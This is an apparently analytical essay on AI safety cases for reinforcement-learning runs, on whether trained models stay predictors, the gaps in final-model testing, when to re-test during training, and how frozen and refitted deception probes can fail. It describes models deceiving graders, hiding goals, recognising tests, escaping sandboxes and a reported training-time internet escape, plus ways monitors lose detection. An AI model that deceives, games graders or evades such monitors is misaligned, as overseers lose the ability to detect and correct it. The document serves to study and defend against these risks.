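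A pure predictor chooses each word because it is likely to come next, and not to make later words easier to predict. It can write the words of a schemer without having a scheme of its own. If post-training leaves the model this way, a developer can reason about its behaviour from the training data by asking who would have written such text. A safety case built on this idea has four premises:

1. The base model is a predictor.
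2. Post-training changes only the condition under which it predicts.
3. The developer can tell which condition the training has selected.
4. Text that meets the condition is safe to act on.

RL weakens the second and third. The mathematics of KL penalties at first seems to support them. In the earlier formula, let the reward be r(x) = β log P(c | x), where P(c | x) is the probability that output x meets some condition c. The best possible model is then

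π*(x) = π₀(x) P(c | x) / Z

This is Bayes's theorem for the probability of x given c, so the trained model is exactly the base model conditioned on c. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends a reward of roughly this form, the logarithm of a person's estimate of the probability that an output has some property. Without a KL penalty, the update is infinite, which amounts to treating the grader's verdict as certainly correct. A cheat that passes the grader then meets the condition as fully as an honest solution does.

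Almost any trained model can be described after the fact as the base model conditioned on something. One can divide the probability the trained model gives each output by the base model's probability and treat the ratio as evidence for some condition. This works as long as the trained model never produces an output to which the base model gave zero probability. The description helps a safety case only if someone can state the condition before seeing how the trained model behaves.

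The condition is easy to identify for some rewards. If a model earns 1 when there is a cat in the picture and 0 otherwise, the condition is that the picture contains a cat. The condition is less clear when people score pictures for beauty. It might be a more beautiful world, the taste of those particular raters, or an artist who wants to please them. Similarly, training for helpfulness could select a helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful, since both would earn the same reward.

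*Conditioning Predictive Models* calls the idea that RL from human feedback only conditions the predictor "plausible, but uncertain", and describes two ways it could be wrong. The first applies if the result of training depends heavily on where it starts. A base model already contains machinery for predicting people who pursue goals. RL might first select a prediction of a very helpful agent, then strip away everything except the part that pursues the goal, which would then choose the model's own actions.

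The second applies if training tends to find the simplest network that scores well, wherever it starts. A prompt supplies the model's condition from outside, but after RL the weights have to store it. A full description of the right kind of helpful agent could be more complicated than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward. Training would then favour a model with the simple goal, and that model could be deceptive, behaving well only to get through training.

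The paper considers its hypothesis more likely if the starting point of training matters, since that starting point is a predictor. It suggests mixing ordinary pretraining into RL, or using a KL penalty, so that the model must remain able to predict text in general. This would preserve the ability, but the model might not be predicting text when it chooses its next action.

Some evidence suggests that RL in practice does more than condition the base model. RL-trained models often settle on one way of earning a high score and stop producing others that are equally good, which exact conditioning would not cause. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) tested several model families on nine collections of text and found that models trained with human feedback were consistently worse at predicting text than their base models. They were worse even on collections of assistant conversations. This is stronger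 evidence than their worse prediction of web pages, which conditioning a model on being an assistant could also cause. The models might have expected better answers than the assistant conversations contain, so the result counts against the predictor view but does not rule it out.

Heavy RL also changes the training data that a safety case has to reason from. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) suggests thinking of a model trained on human preferences as a raw model trained on extra text produced by raters and users. In the parity example, the extra text would be 11 trillion tokens of the model's own rollouts, selected by a program, and would make up more than two-fifths of everything the model trained on. None of it would be written by a person or recorded from the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that training on a model's own outputs can lead it to predict what an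 AI would write instead of what a human would. If that happens, knowledge of human authors is a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

Hubinger later attributed more of the risk to causes outside the predictor view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he recalls that at the start of 2024 he gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that scaling up pretraining alone would cause catastrophic misalignment. He gave 10 to 15 per cent for RL accidentally selecting misaligned personas, and 20 to 25 per cent for misaligned agents being selected by large amounts of RL that rewards results on long real-world tasks. These are one researcher's judgements, but developers have since been scaling up the kind of training that worried him most.

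The predictor argument might support a safety case for a model with light post-training, a KL penalty that the developer never resets, and rewards with an obvious meaning. For a model near parity, it fails as a main argument, though it can still be a useful source of hypotheses. Tests of the final model can confirm particular predictions of the argument, but they can't show that the model is still a predictor on untested inputs.

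### What tests of the final model leave uncovered

One reply to all three arguments is that developers already test the final model, so they don't need to infer anything about it from the base model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether frontier models sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* also argued that capability tests were enough for the models available at the time, because those models lacked the abilities that the most severe risks require.

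The reply is right wherever developers can test the question directly. If a base-model result conflicts with a test of the final model, and both measured the same thing well, the developer should rely on the test of the final model. But tests cover only the inputs that testers try. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs that make a model misbehave catastrophically but are too rare to turn up in testing. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.03 per cent, or 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. Even that estimate holds only if testers' inputs resemble real ones, and users will collectively put far more effort than testers into getting around a model's safeguards.

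Base-model evidence can apply to inputs that nobody has tried. If the network never learned a fact, no prompt can draw it out, and developers can run a probe on every conversation after release. Knowing the training text can also help testers choose what to test. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". They think it extremely unlikely that any part of post-training encouraged this goal, which is a cliché of writing about dangerous AI. Someone who knew how often the cliché appears in pretraining text would have a reason to try that prompt.

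Passing a set of safety tests is more reassuring when the tests are more likely to trigger the dangerous behaviour. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden dangerous behaviour, and that the tests would reveal it 10 per cent of the time if it exists. If the model passes, the probability falls only to 18 per cent. If evidence from the base model had justified a starting estimate of 2 per cent, passing would lower it to 1.8 per cent. For behaviour that is hard to trigger, almost all of the reassurance comes from the starting estimate, which heavy RL makes harder to defend.

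If a finding concerns behaviour that auditors' tests don't trigger, they can't check directly whether it has transferred to the final model. They can check related behaviour that the tests do trigger and assume the rest is similar. Checking that a model lacks certain knowledge is easier, because auditors can fine-tune a copy of the final model, as described earlier, to see whether the knowledge is only hidden, without having to find the right prompt. No equally good method exists for a disposition that appears only in rare situations, because fine-tuning a model to misbehave would show only that it can learn to.

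## When and how to re-test during a reinforcement-learning run

A test result applies only to the weights tested, and an RL run changes the weights at every step. If the developer tests only the final model, nobody examines the unfinished one while it runs code and uses tools. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that on 20 September 2026 a model OpenAI was still training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Developers need a rule for when an assessment expires during a run, and a test that takes little enough time and compute to repeat each time one does.

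### What sets off a new assessment

The older company rules mostly based re-testing on compute and time. Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from October 2024, called for a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. Effective compute includes gains from better methods as well as more hardware, so adopting a method that gets the same result from half the operations counts as doubling the compute.

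The first version of the policy set the interval at three months. Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's public change log that it missed that deadline once by three days and lengthened the interval so that its teams would not rush the work of bringing out a model's abilities. The first version also required a buffer of six times the effective compute between a model that passed and one that would be dangerous. In the same entry, Anthropic acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer and could not confidently predict one with its techniques.

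Version 3, from February 2026, relies more on a regular schedule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover every publicly deployed model, plus any internally deployed model that Anthropic thinks adds significant risk beyond its public ones. A checkpoint partway through an RL run belongs to neither group unless employees have started using it. Version 3.3, from May, refines the rules for updates between reports.

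In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges its training processes "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden misalignment throughout a model. A new kind of RL environment could undermine that judgment well before the next report is due. Anthropic also acknowledges that dangerous abilities and dispositions might change suddenly with scale.

OpenAI also tied testing to compute at first. A forum post from the time, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, describes a 2023 draft that required tests at every doubling of effective compute, after fine-tuning the model for the dangerous ability being tested. The version OpenAI adopted in April 2025 is organised around levels of ability. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind uses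 alert thresholds, which are test scores that indicate a model is nearing a dangerous level of ability. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's commitment to have governance bodies review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold.

A rule based on a model's abilities tracks danger more closely than one based on compute, but it works only if someone tests those abilities in time. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared three companies' policies, found that they typically planned tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. Testing during training could mean running the tests every week or only once.

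European rules also use compute, but to decide who is responsible for a model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor's figure of 85 per cent for Composer 2.5 would put it far above that threshold. A company's RL on its own base model doesn't create a new provider.

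The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the law, is closer to a re-test rule. Companies that sign it commit to running lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can be based on time, training compute or stage of development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the EU's rules and California's, covers the company's released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight.

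### What compute triggers miss

Suppose a developer assesses a model at the end of pretraining and then begins RL. Counting only raw operations, each threshold corresponds to the following amount of RL in the parity example:

| Threshold | RL compute relative to pretraining | RL share | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the original compute (European Commission) | 33% | 25% | 75 million |
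| Doubling (OpenAI's 2023 draft) | 100% | 50% | 225 million |
| Fourfold (Anthropic's earlier rule) | 300% | 75% | 675 million |

A developer could raise a model's RL compute from zero to the amount used in pretraining without triggering a rule that requires re-testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, because total compute would only double. Effective compute would rise faster if RL improved ability more per operation than pretraining did, but someone would have to measure that, and it isn't clear what to measure for dispositions.

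*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* made a similar objection before RL runs grew so large. It pointed out that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, had emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. It preferred OpenAI's smaller steps because something else might change the risk within a threefold increase. With RL, even a doubling is a very wide gap between tests. The RL runs that Shi and colleagues studied had about 1/600 as many rollouts as the parity example, yet they changed which questions the models got right.

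A trigger based on how well the model predicts text could do even worse. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek technology news article, reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how capable AI systems may become, based on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with an average loss of 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

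Perplexity is a sensible measure of progress in pretraining, which trains a model to lower it, but RL rewards something else. In the earlier comparison, models trained with human feedback predicted text worse than their base models. Judged by perplexity, a model could therefore appear to become less capable during RL while it was learning to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI's proposed requirements for passing the first limit would instead focus on whether monitors can still follow what the model is doing.

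### Triggers closer to the change

Counting training steps is simple, and an outsider can check the count against a log. But the count doesn't reflect the learning rate, and a step at a high rate moves the weights further than a step at a low one. It also doesn't show whether the new tasks involve solving arithmetic puzzles or breaking into computers.

The spacing of the tests also matters. In the main run of Du, Tang and colleagues, features strengthened mostly in the first 50 of 600 steps. A developer could test at step 25 and then each time the number of steps doubles, which takes eight tests to reach step 3,200. If the eight tests were evenly spaced, the first would not come until step 400. However, the doubling schedule leaves a gap of 1,600 steps before the last test, and reasoning kept improving late in the study's longer run. Limiting the gap between tests would fix this but require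 a few more tests.

KL divergence is a better guide to how far the outputs have moved, but an average over all prompts can miss a large change on rare ones. If ten prompts out of 10,000 give the model an opportunity to cheat, and its behaviour shifts by 10 bits on those ten alone, the average is 0.01 bits, and a re-test trigger set at 0.1 bits would not fire. Developers would need a separate average for each group of prompts that a safety finding depends on.

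They would also have to measure from the last model they tested, not from the last checkpoint. Suppose a run has ten stretches that each move the model 0.002 bits in the same direction. Small divergences grow with the square of the distance, so the total is about 0.2 bits. The divergence from the tested model passes 0.1 bits in the eighth stretch, but the divergence from one checkpoint to the next never exceeds 0.002. A developer that resets its KL reference during the run and logs only the divergence from the current reference would have the same problem.

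Neither version detects internal changes that don't affect the outputs but can still break a probe. Measuring the drift of chosen features or probe directions detects some of these changes, and developers can do it often because it needs no labels. However, it covers only the features or directions they chose, and a large drift may not matter. For example, if honest and deceptive text both score higher than before, the probe may still separate them just as well.

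Published experiments don't show how many bits of KL divergence, or how much drift, it takes before a safety finding stops holding. Until a developer has compared these measures with full re-tests from its own earlier runs, any threshold is partly a guess. A developer could reasonably re-test when either measure passes its provisional threshold, and also limit the steps or compute between re-tests in case both measures miss something.

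A change in the training setup also calls for a re-test, even if little compute has been used since the last one. A new grader can reward behaviour that the old one punished, and search tools can supply knowledge that a filter removed. Anthropic already does something similar for training methods. It assesses the safety and monitorability of major algorithmic advances before using them in training, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that legislation require risk assessments. Mathur reports that companies would have to complete them before training a new frontier model or using it internally.

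### What OpenAI asks for before a run continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that the field can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

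The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines for RL training, not deployment. Under these guidelines, developers should clean their training data with AI agents and manual checks, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the environment. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds for blocking the run. They should not give automated graders access to a model's chain of thought, because rewarding or punishing its contents could teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors.

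OpenAI recommends using intermediate checkpoints from frontier runs, after a safety analysis, to attack the sandboxes that hold the models. If a checkpoint escapes, the developer learns that the containment is too weak for a model it already has. Testing the base model could not have settled this, because the model may have learned to escape during RL.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the safety lead and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. Otherwise, one bad checkpoint could affect the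 next base model through its saved rollouts.

OpenAI had already tightened its practice in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused RL on its latest deployment models for two weeks and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold while smaller runs supplied some of that evidence. For its more capable models, classifiers now read internal activations at every token during RL and evaluations that involve tools, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute.

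OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors. In the earlier formula, generating a token takes 2N of the 8N operations per rollout token, so monitoring would add about 5 per cent to the operations in an RL run, and a larger percentage to the chip time. The classifiers are a kind of probe. If OpenAI fitted them to an earlier checkpoint, they could get worse during the run they monitor, and checking every token would not reveal the decline.

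By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company tests monitorability (how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour) during training as well as before deployment. The reviews set clear points at which an earlier assessment expires. But a long RL run can take place entirely within the research stage, so the protection also depends on how often OpenAI requires a decision on whether to continue the run.

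System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain some results from intermediate training snapshots. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests on several snapshots, including versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. In the Sonnet 4.5 card's comparison described above, the same internal intervention produced less misconduct in the final model than in an earlier snapshot. Two snapshots can show that something changed, but working out when and why would require tests at several more points, matched to changes in tasks and graders.

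### The frozen and the refitted probe

A developer can repeat one fairly simple test throughout the run to re-check findings about internal representations. Suppose the finding is that a probe built on the base model detects deception.

1. Before RL, collect labelled examples of honest and deceptive text and set some aside for testing. Fit the probe to the base model's activations on the rest, choose an alarm threshold, and freeze both.
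2. At each checkpoint, run the frozen probe on the test examples. Record how much deceptive text it catches and how much honest text it flags.
3. Keep the probe's direction, but move the threshold until the false-alarm rate is back where it started. Record detection again.
4. Fit a new probe to the checkpoint's own activations, with as many training examples as before, and run it on the same test examples.
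5. Compare the results with a limit on acceptable loss that the developer set before the run.

Take the earlier example of a probe whose scores form two bell curves, but with a stricter alarm threshold. Measured in standard deviations, the honest scores centre on 0, the deceptive ones on μ, and the threshold is t. Then

detection = Φ(μ − t) and false alarms = Φ(−t)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Setting t at 2.33 gives 1 per cent false alarms, and with μ at 3 the probe detects 75 per cent of deceptive text. If RL lowers the deceptive scores by one standard deviation, μ is 2 and detection drops to 37 per cent, while false alarms stay at 1 per cent.

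The alarm would miss 63 per cent of deceptive text instead of 25. Lowering the threshold to 1.33 would restore 75 per cent detection but raise false alarms to 9 per cent. A common measure of a probe's accuracy, the chance that a random deceptive text scores higher than a random honest one, would understate the problem because it falls only from 98 to 92 per cent.

Step 3 matters when all the scores shift together. If the honest scores had also fallen by one standard deviation, detection at the old threshold would again be 37 per cent, but false alarms would drop to 0.04 per cent. A team that watched only honest conversations might think the monitor had improved. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation would then fully restore the probe's performance.

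If moving the threshold doesn't help, the refitted probe narrows down the explanation:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works about as well | The finding has transferred |
| Fails | Works | The concept has moved to a different direction |
| Fails | Fails | The model has lost the concept or encodes it in another way |
| Works | Fails | The new probe had too few or poor examples |

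When the concept has moved, the developer can use the new probe from then on, but should also re-test other monitors built on the same base model, since whatever moved one direction may have moved others. The developer can also run the new probe on the base model. If it works there too, the new direction was probably available before RL, and training made the old one less useful.

A refitted probe can seem more accurate than it is. If a layer's activations contain 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit 100 training examples perfectly, even with random labels, so the only results that count are those on examples held back from fitting. Refitting with shuffled labels is a useful control, because the resulting probe should do no better than chance on held-back text. The new probe may also detect money instead of deception if most of the deceptive examples are about money.

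When both probes fail, the developer can try other layers, later points in the text, or a classifier that doesn't depend on a single direction. If one of those works, the model still represents the concept, but in another form. If none works and the model still makes false statements, the developer has to check the model's claims against records instead.

The developer has to test the probes both on a fixed set of examples from before the run and on new text that the current checkpoint wrote. Running the fixed examples through every checkpoint isolates the change in the network. The new text is necessary because, after heavy RL, a model may mislead people in ways that none of the fixed examples contain.

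### The cost of testing again

Collecting labelled examples is likely to be the most demanding part of re-testing. A hundred deceptive examples are plenty to distinguish a 75 per cent detection rate from 37 per cent, since the margin of error is under 10 points either way. A developer would need about 1,250 fresh examples for each of the two checkpoints to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall from 75 to 70 per cent. If the behaviour occurs in one rollout in 10,000, collecting each set would take 12.5 million rollouts, nearly 6 per cent of the number in the parity example, and someone would have to identify the deceptive ones.

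The developer has to find examples of deception without using the existing probe, for instance by comparing a random sample of the model's reports with its action logs. Examples found with the probe would include only deception that it still detects, so its detection rate on them would look nearly perfect even if it missed most deception elsewhere. Instructing the model to lie produces examples quickly, but the model may represent a lie it was asked to tell differently from one that it tells to satisfy a grader.

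Frequent testing also produces false alarms that the probe has got worse. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of showing a decline that hasn't happened, twenty independent tests have a 64 per cent chance of showing at least one. Repeating the test on fresh examples before stopping a run would remove most of these false alarms. Discarding unwelcome results, or choosing the checkpoint the probe flags least, would favour models whose deception the probe misses.

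Outside auditors can't do any of this without access to the checkpoints or their activations. Storage is a small obstacle, because a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes, and forty checkpoints would take 80. Security is a bigger obstacle, since each extra copy could be stolen. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, who could run the tests on the company's own machines. A developer could also run an auditor's frozen probe itself and return the scores. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer had used the right checkpoint, unless the developer kept tamper-proof records of checkpoints and scores, as OpenAI proposes for agent transcripts.

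Labelled examples are harder to collect when models recognise tests. If the model in the earlier example misbehaved in 10 per cent of the scenarios it took to be real, but recognised 90 per cent of all scenarios as tests, auditors would need about 10,000 scenarios to collect 100 cases. Those cases would come only from scenarios the model mistook for real use, which may differ from ordinary use in ways that affect the probe.

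OpenAI's blocking thresholds would stop a run before recognition became that common, if the developer could measure it. Counting how often a model writes that it is in a test gives only a lower bound on recognition, and training against such remarks could reduce the count without changing what the model recognises. Rollouts recorded during ordinary work are a better source of examples, though the behaviour is usually rarer there and more expensive to label.
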